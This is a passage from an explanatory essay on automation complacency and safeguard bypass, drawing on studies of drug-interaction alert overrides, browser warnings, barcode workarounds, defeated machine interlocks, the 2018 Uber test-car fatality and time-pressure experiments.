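Checking a reliable machine as often as an unreliable one wastes time, and checking everything can cancel the benefit of having the machine. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. It may therefore be unfair to call people complacent when they check less. Alberdi (2009) argues that complacency often seems the natural explanation for errors that actually come from complex decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the particular case, the person's skill and the computer's design.

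Checking a command is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous, times the chance that checking catches the danger, times the damage avoided, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a developer's time costs £60 an hour, reading a command takes ten seconds, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading catches 80% of those. Each reading costs about 17p, so it is worthwhile only if the average dangerous command would do more than about £210 of damage. By that standard, a sensible developer would approve without reading any command that touches only scratch files, and would read any that touches a customer database, rather than let attention decline equally for everything.

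The low-prevalence effect can be sensible in the same way. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should raise an alarm when the evidence satisfies this condition:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of cases that are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be in a dangerous case than in a safe one. The table assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of case, and that dangerous cases look two standard deviations more suspicious on average:

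| Dangerous cases | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms among safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2% | Same as a false alarm | 49 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 times a false alarm | 1 | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer's eyesight is equally good in all three rows. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a rational reviewer misses most of the rare dangers. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reviewer should be as quick to raise an alarm as when half the cases were dangerous. A higher miss rate for rare targets can therefore be rational, but it is a bad policy when a miss means an undetected cancer and a false alarm usually means a second examination, or when a miss means a lost database and a false alarm means a minute's delay.

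To tell sensible sampling from neglect, researchers can look at what people gain by checking less. In the flight simulation, if people whose automation had constant reliability had ignored the gauges to do better elsewhere, they should have scored higher on the joystick and fuel tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference on either task. People whose automation alternated in reliability caught more failures without doing measurably worse on those tasks, which suggests that the constant-reliability group could have done so too.

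Researchers can also compare how often people looked with how often they should have. Catching few failures doesn't prove that someone looked too rarely, because they may have looked at a sensible rate and been unlucky, or looked and not recognised the fault. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best strategy for a flight simulation of this kind. The best rate of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so people who looked less because the software was reliable were making a mistake. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

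Some of what looked like complacency in 1993 may therefore have been people starting with a poor strategy and slowly improving it, rather than starting well and becoming careless. They would still have missed failures, but early practice with the machine's failures would then be more promising than reminders to stay alert.

Another question is whether people resume checking when the machine gets worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analyse an experiment in which people used an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. Its reliability then either stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10% without any alert, and participants had to infer any decline from occasional errors.

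A small decline is hard to detect even with perfect attention. Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Someone who knows the original rate and counts every error would need about 300 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If accuracy fell to 80%, they would need about 85 decisions. A reviewer who doesn't notice that a coding agent has become slightly worse after an update may therefore have been paying full attention. This is a much weaker explanation for the participants in the flight simulation who kept missing faults after the software had stopped catching any.

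## Why do people override warnings that are usually false alarms?

People have little reason to read a warning that is usually wrong. The Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings had often seen similar warnings appear because market data was missing. Hospital doctors have the same experience with drug alerts, and researchers have studied their responses for more than twenty years.

Alert fatigue could come from overload, when people face more warnings than they have time or attention to sort through. It could also come from learned disbelief, when experience has taught them that a warning rarely means danger. Fewer alerts should help an overloaded doctor, even if those alerts are no more accurate, but a doctor who has stopped believing the alerts will override one even when it is the only alert that afternoon. Some researchers add a third cause, habituation, in which people notice a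 warning less because they have seen it before, even if it was true each time.

Few studies measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it, which used the number of alerts. They suggest measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. By that standard, a doctor who overrode 90% of alerts in the first week and still overrides 90% isn't fatigued, and may have had good reasons for overriding them from the start.

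### How a drug-interaction alert works

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. When the doctor selects it, the software checks it against the patient's other medicines and shows an interrupting alert if the pair is in its database of interactions. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and its possible effects, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

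An alert can be right about the drugs but useless for the patient if, for example, the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose and booked a blood test. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged most of one system's alerts correct in content but many irrelevant to the patient.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still be following its advice. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) lists "Will monitor" as one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding. If the alert recommended monitoring and the doctor does it, the safeguard has worked, even though the log shows an override.

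### Why an accurate system produces mostly false alarms

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe:

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alert | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

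The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. The general formula is:

predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders that the software catches, and f is the share of safe orders that it flags. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), which is again about 1.8%.

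Safe orders far outnumber dangerous ones, so catching more of the dangerous ones barely raises the predictive value. If the software caught all 100 dangerous orders, the predictive value would rise only to 2.0%. If it still caught 90 but flagged 1% of safe orders instead of 5%, the predictive value would rise to 8.3%.

A doctor who wrote 20 orders a day would see about one alert a day, but a real one only roughly every 11 working weeks. The doctor might not learn that it was real, because harm from a bad drug combination can take days to appear and may look like a symptom of the patient's illness.

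If alerts have a predictive value of 1.8%, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 98.2% of them, but so would a doctor who heeded 1.8% at random. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that something like the second case may happen through "probability matching", in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful.

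If the danger is serious, every alert is still worth reading. At ten seconds per alert, a doctor would spend about nine and a half minutes reading for each real one, which is little time to spend on preventing a major bleed. So a low predictive value justifies overriding most alerts, but only after reading them.

Real systems may flag more than 5% of orders. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which combined 16 studies, found a 13% prevalence of interaction alerts and a 90% override rate. If 13% of orders produced an alert and 1 in 1,000 orders was dangerous, fewer than 1% of alerts would warn of a real danger, even if the software caught every dangerous order. But the studies varied enormously, and the share of orders that are dangerous differs between hospitals.

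### How often doctors override alerts, and what harm follows

O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Nearly twenty years earlier, van der Sijs and colleagues' review of 17 papers, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The older review also covered other kinds of drug alert, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a large improvement.

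Expert reviewers agree with most overrides, but not all. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers then judged 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and considered 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as very low blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

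These findings don't fit the worked example. If only 1.8% of alerts were real, doctors who overrode every alert would be wrong at most 1.8% of the time, yet the reviewers judged almost a third of overrides inappropriate. The screened alerts may have been much more relevant than those in the example. Or reviewers may apply a broader standard than danger, and count an override as inappropriate if the doctor should have ordered an extra blood test. Different standards may also help explain why the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues found.

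Wong and colleagues found that about four in five alert overrides in intensive care were appropriate, according to a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions. But inappropriate overrides were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. At those rates, inappropriate overrides would account for about 60% of the harm. The other 40% would follow overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, so better responses to alerts could not prevent all the harm.

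Injuries seem to be uncommon. An earlier study by Wong's group drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events, according to a summary from AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety network (*Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, 2017). These events were more likely when the doctor was wrong to override the alert.

A better way to measure what alerts achieve is to compare patients whose doctors receive them with patients whose doctors don't. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight such studies with 43,413 patients, seven of them randomised trials. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated odds of these interactions were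 14% lower with alerts, but the data were compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Alerts may therefore prevent some harm, but the evidence is too weak to establish this, and it doesn't support the idea that every override comes close to causing serious harm.

### Overload or disbelief?

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

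Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, as one would expect from overload. However, clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. Yearly totals are a poor measure of hurry, because a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during each appointment as a full-time one. The study had no data on time pressure, so it can't settle whether time pressure matters.

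Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, with acceptance 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had received for the same patient within a year. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a source of overload because each takes effort to dismiss, but learned disbelief explains the pattern at least as well. A doctor who judged a drug combination safe for a patient in March has little reason to reconsider it in June. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient.

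*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found an even clearer sign that doctors use what they know about the patient. If the patient had taken the drug before, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were only 3% of the odds for a new drug. For example, a clinician who accepted one in five alerts about new drugs would accept fewer than one in a hundred about drugs the patient had already taken. Tiredness can't easily explain this difference, because it should affect responses to alerts about new drugs just as much.

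Doctors also override alerts when they see very few. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found that doctors in the hospitals studied saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day and overrode 95.1% of those about drug interactions. Doctors who saw more alerts did not override a significantly larger share, and Bryant and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue doesn't seem to contribute. This is strong evidence against overload, but weaker evidence against learned disbelief, because 1.3 alerts a day is about 300 in a working year, enough for doctors to learn that most alerts are irrelevant.

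Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, compared the effect of alerts in the same visit with the effect of alerts over the previous 90 days. They followed one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, which told doctors that a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. It did not interrupt them, and they could respond by recording a diagnosis, opening guidance or confirming that treatment was under way. The study covered 418 doctors and 55,649 visits. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, Murad and colleagues estimated these response rates:

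| Alerts the doctor had seen in the past 90 days | Doctors responded |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Other alerts in the same visit mattered less. Doctors responded to an alert 35.2% of the time when there were no others and 29.7% when there were three or more. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, but responses declined gradually over the following months. Overload alone should have reduced responses at once, so the slow decline suggests that doctors were learning to pay less attention.

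The depression alert was no less accurate than before, so doctors may have paid less attention to it because of other, less useful alerts. But the study can't fully separate disbelief from workload, since a doctor who saw 720 alerts in three months probably also saw many patients. Doctors could also treat depression without clicking anything in the alert, and those who saw it often may have stopped using its buttons.

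These results may be compatible with those of Ancker and colleagues, who looked for a decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders and found a clear one only for the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues tracked how long each reminder had been in use, while Murad and colleagues counted all the alerts a doctor had recently seen. The New York clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have formed their view of alerts before the new ones arrived.

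When a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, the override rate can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour, so the fall does not by itself show that disbelief was causing overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would accept the same 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate would be 86%. To show that trust had returned, researchers would need to find that pharmacists heeded more of the remaining alerts than before.

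In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff mentioned both causes, along with time pressure and bad timing. One doctor described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about something else. Another participant had given up on the system's alerts altogether, saying "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". People can evidently stop believing alerts entirely without feeling fatigued, so surveys about whether alerts tire staff may miss this disbelief.

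### Browser warnings

Web browsers are a useful comparison because some of their warnings are nearly always true and others are often false. A malware or phishing warning appears when a site is on a list of sites that attack computers or trick people into giving away passwords, and the list contains very few mistakes. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site badly or let its security certificate expire.

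Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings from people who had agreed to share usage data from Chrome or Firefox. They counted how often people clicked through to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings that were nearly always true and were much more likely to ignore the kind that was often false. This is consistent with people learning to distrust warnings that are often wrong, and it contradicts the common view that people click through every security warning. The comparison is imperfect because the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

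The large gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates on SSL warnings partly reflects differences in what was counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned them on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one suspicious site but proceeds to another nine times. Their click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked access completely for certain important sites, so its figures omit some cases in which people would have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

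In Chrome, 47% of users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the site did so within 3.5 seconds. Chrome users also clicked through the most common SSL error faster and more often than the rarer ones. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, though someone who sees the same error every day on a familiar site may have good reason to proceed.

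Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users bypassed these warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, then click as many times as they need to.

Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. For phishing warnings, the figures were 34.8% and 8.9%. Linux users may have felt safe from malware written mainly for Windows, but Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so these figures don't show that skilled users always take more risks.

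Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steered people toward the safe choice. In a field experiment, the share who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and Google released the new design in Chrome 37. But the redesign did not achieve its main aim, which was to make people understand the warning. Such cues are enough when the safe choice is always the same, but they are less useful when someone has to judge each case.

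### What repeated warnings do to attention

People can also stop noticing a warning that has never been false. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, studied this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. When people see the same image again, parts of the brain respond less strongly. Kirwan and colleagues treat this effect, called repetition suppression, as a sign of habituation to security warnings.

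The change can happen quickly. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes imaging research in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped substantially after people had seen a warning twice. It also describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

Neither result proves that people have stopped caring about the danger. People recognise a message much faster once they have read it, and the brain responds less to many kinds of repeated image, not only to warnings. The risk is greatest when warnings for different actions look the same. A coding agent's permission prompt has the same layout whether the command lists files or deletes them, so a developer who recognises the box in half a second may not notice the command.

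### Barcode checks that nurses work around

Hospitals also use barcodes to check medication at the bedside. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. If the scan fails, the nurse has to delay the drug or find another way to give it.

Koppel and colleagues documented 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes in 2008, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to their computer carts. Others scanned medicines for several patients in advance and carried them on one cart. Scanning a copied barcode produces a match on the screen, and the hospital's records would list a completed check, but the scan doesn't show that the right patient is in the bed.

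Many of the obstacles are equipment problems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, lists a shortage of devices, unreliable network connections, poor maintenance, and drugs or wristbands without a working barcode. It also reports interruptions and a slower routine with more steps, so time matters too. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of four Dutch hospitals, describes workarounds as a way for nurses to cope with the technology's shortcomings.

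A smudged wristband that won't scan causes a kind of false alarm, because it stops the nurse even though the drug and the patient may both be correct. A doctor can dismiss a false drug alert with a click, but a nurse whose scan fails may have no quick way to satisfy the check, and the patient still needs the medicine. Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode gets the nurse past the check, and it also saves a walk to the bedside when the scanner is working.

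## Is pressure for speed the cause, or are the safeguards badly made?

Pressure for speed is a real cause of bypass, but it can't be the whole explanation. People also attribute bypass to badly made safeguards and to a reasonable decision to save effort, and there is good evidence for all three explanations. A nurse who scans a copied barcode, for example, may be short of time, may have a wristband that won't scan, or may have decided that the check isn't worth the walk to the bedside. In experiments, time pressure makes people rely more on a machine in some tasks but not in others, and people accept plenty of bad advice even without a deadline.

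Those who blame pressure argue that people would do the check if they had time. Wells Fargo's signers had to finish by noon, and Goldman's staff had thousands of requests waiting. On this view, people should bypass a safeguard less often when they have more time, even if the safeguard stays the same.

Those who blame the safeguards point out that many interrupt necessary work or don't show people what they need to know. Citigroup's warning box, with 711 messages and one button to dismiss most of them, did both. If they are right, people will bypass a bad safeguard even when they have time, and keep using a good one when they are busy. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but hardly any of its individual commands, which fits this explanation.

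The third view is that people skip checks whose burden outweighs their benefit. If so, they should skip checks more often where a check is burdensome or the danger is small. Banks seem to behave this way. They make little use of an exemption that would let them skip confirmations on transfers, where a prompt loses them few sales.

These explanations overlap. A guard that adds a minute to every job is badly made because it wastes time, and the minute matters more to someone with a quota. A worker might say "I did it to save time" under any of the three explanations, so we can't settle the question from stated reasons alone.

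### Defeated guards on German machines

Some of the most detailed evidence on why people bypass safeguards comes from factories. A computer-controlled milling machine typically has a door with an interlock, a switch that lets the machine run only while the door is shut. An operator who wants a clear view of the cutter can detach the metal tongue that the door normally pushes into the switch and leave it in the switch permanently, so that the machine runs with the door open. An interlock involves no human approval, so it isn't a human-in-the-loop safeguard, but operators and employers face a similar choice between getting on with the work and keeping a protection that interrupts it.

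*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports two surveys on metalworking by Germany's statutory accident insurers. In one, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists, estimated that workers had bypassed or disabled nearly 37% of guards, permanently or temporarily. This figure is an average of their estimates, not a count. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

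Respondents answered an open question about why people defeat guards. Saving time or working faster accounted for about 22% of the answers, time or performance pressure for 14%, and higher production for 7%. So about 43% of the answers concerned time, but only the 14% clearly described pressure. Someone who wants to finish sooner may have a supervisor waiting, or may just dislike opening and closing a door. Other common answers were convenience, poor ergonomics and underestimating the danger. Many respondents were also explaining other people's behaviour.

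The other survey examined 202 cases of bypassed guards that inspectors had found or staff had reported to them. About a quarter of operators said bypassing the guard made the work faster or more productive, and a similar share said it let them watch the process. Just over 9% said the work required it. Where workers had bypassed guards for automatic running or for setting up a job, 30–40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the task without bypassing the guard, a problem that extra time would not have solved. Most of these machines were not old, as 58% dated from 1995 or later.

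Bad design explains less of why guards stayed defeated. After defeating a guard for a particular task, workers left it defeated during ordinary automatic production in 69% of cases, although respondents thought people could quickly undo 90% of the changes. Operators rated the danger of the practice at 2.53 on average on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because after a thousand uses without an accident, people come to believe that accidents never happen. These operators may have been weighing the guards' drawbacks against the risk of defeating them, but underestimating that risk.

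Employers often knew that guards were being defeated. Respondents to the general survey estimated that about a third of firms tolerated it. The figure was almost 60% in the inspected cases, but more tolerance is to be expected in firms where inspectors had already found a defeated guard. Far fewer firms demanded it. About 14% of operators said that others expected them to bypass guards, and some of that pressure came from colleagues. Apfeld and colleagues conclude that the firm itself actively expected it in about 7% of cases. Most managers who allowed bypassing therefore did not demand it, unlike Wells Fargo's managers, who ordered staff to stop reading.

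*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey of 839 people by DGUV, the insurers' national association, covered 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they had done so permanently. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier survey asked about guards in metalworking and the later one asked about machines in all industries. For wood and metalworking alone, the later figure was 39.6%. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed that bypass had become rarer over the previous ten years.

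About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where they did not. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but managers may also tolerate it because some machines are barely usable with the safeguards in place.

The later survey's strongest evidence for the design explanation is a comparison between types of safeguard. Some 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches into it. DGUV notes that people generally find such devices less of a hindrance. The same respondents answered both questions about the same companies, so deadlines alone can't easily explain the threefold difference.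 But light barriers are harder to defeat, which may account for part of it.

According to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a trade-press report on a two-year project for Britain's workplace safety regulator, poor machine design was also a major influence on operators who defeated interlocks, and guards often made it harder for them to do their jobs.

### The Uber test vehicle, 18 March 2018

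On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's experimental software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which made her a switch rather than a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

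Uber had removed or weakened three protections. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

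Uber's own software could also brake, but it held back for one second after detecting an emergency. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the software's maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

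The third protection was a second employee in each car. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to one employee.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changed its classification, discarded her earlier positions each time, and failed to predict her path |
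| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began its one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ended and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

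The board's findings about motives give only limited support to the idea that Uber was in a hurry. The board described the decision to disable Volvo's braking as "a response to technical complexities", and reported that Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Uber gave a reason connected with speed only for the move to one operator, which it said allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The board's criticism of that move was that it removed a protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, not that Uber was rushing to meet a deadline.

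Uber faced real technical obstacles but could overcome them. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radars' frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking took priority, removed the one-second delay and put a second employee back in each car. Saving time or money is a plausible reason for not making these changes earlier, but the later fixes don't prove it. Uber also resumed at a maximum of 25 mph instead of 45 mph, which may be why it saw no increase in false alarms.

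Whatever the motive, the remaining safeguard was badly made. Uber's software depended on the operator to handle emergencies but didn't alert her when it started holding back the brakes. The alarm came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the crash.

### What happens when researchers add a deadline

Unlike surveys and accident reports, experiments can show what the same people would have done with more time, because researchers decide who has to hurry.

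In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation before answering. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

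In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. People who saw the AI's answer first followed 51% of its inferior or wrong recommendations without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with the timers kept up their faster pace after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden part of the effect. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. People who saw the AI's advice first relied on it too much significantly more often under time pressure (p = 0.008).

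So hurrying people can make them less critical of a machine, but they weren't very critical to begin with. The 51% doesn't come from entirely unhurried work, because some participants were already used to the timers and everyone had to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. It also includes recommendations that were valid but not the best, which people might reasonably accept as good enough. Still, most of the overreliance remained when the timers were removed.

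The effect of a safeguard's design also seemed to depend on time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw the AI's answer first, while others had to give their own answer before seeing it. Without a timer, overreliance did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first relied on it significantly more than those who had to answer first. A poorly designed check that works tolerably when people have time may therefore fail when they are rushed.

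Time pressure had mixed effects on experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did half of the images in each round under a time limit. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate of their own for a wrong one from the AI. The time limit made these errors larger and increased experts' overall reliance on the AI. It did not make the errors more frequent, but with only 28 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

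Relying more on a machine isn't always a mistake. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission. Those under time pressure depended more on an automated aid, and this improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. This result is even more awkward for supporters of human review. Under time pressure, people tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it did.

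Rieger and Manzey (2020) did not find this benefit when they had people screen luggage X-rays with or without an automated aid. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, they report that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of two experiments, and that people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that time pressure can even reduce reliance on a machine.

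These experiments give better evidence of cause than any survey, and they show that the effect of pressure depends on the task. But they probably understate the effect of pressure at work. Participants had to answer each case, whereas Goldman's staff could clear thousands of requests with one key. Participants who ran out of time also lost at most a small bonus, while an employee may lose a job. The closest thing to a workplace test is the Wells Fargo manager's study, but she gave her staff both more time and an instruction to read, so the study can't separate the two effects.

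### Three theories of how safeguards weaken

Most experiments end within hours, but organisations can weaken a safeguard over years. Safety researchers have three well-known theories of how this happens, which differ on how much the people involved know.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described three boundaries on work, beyond which the organisation goes broke, staff have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People may not know where that boundary is until they cross it. Extra protections can make it harder to see, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold.

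Uber's cars fit the last point well. They had covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and each missing protection mattered little as long as the software interpreted the road correctly or the operator was watching. Rasmussen's theory also predicts that cost pressure will gradually weaken protections unless something counteracts it. The theory would be less convincing if organisations removed safeguards just as often when money and time were plentiful, or if safety practices stayed the same while cost pressure increased. Uber designed its system to run without Volvo's braking, so the lack of that braking is not a clear example of drift. The German surveys don't show a clear increase in bypassing either, though the insurers' campaigns and stricter rules may have counteracted the pressure.

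Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, puts less weight on gradual decline. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he argues that people constantly make an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, because making sure takes time away from acting. They use shortcuts, such as assuming that a colleague will check later. These shortcuts usually work, and very little would get done without them, but a shortcut that has worked for a hundred days may still lead to an accident.

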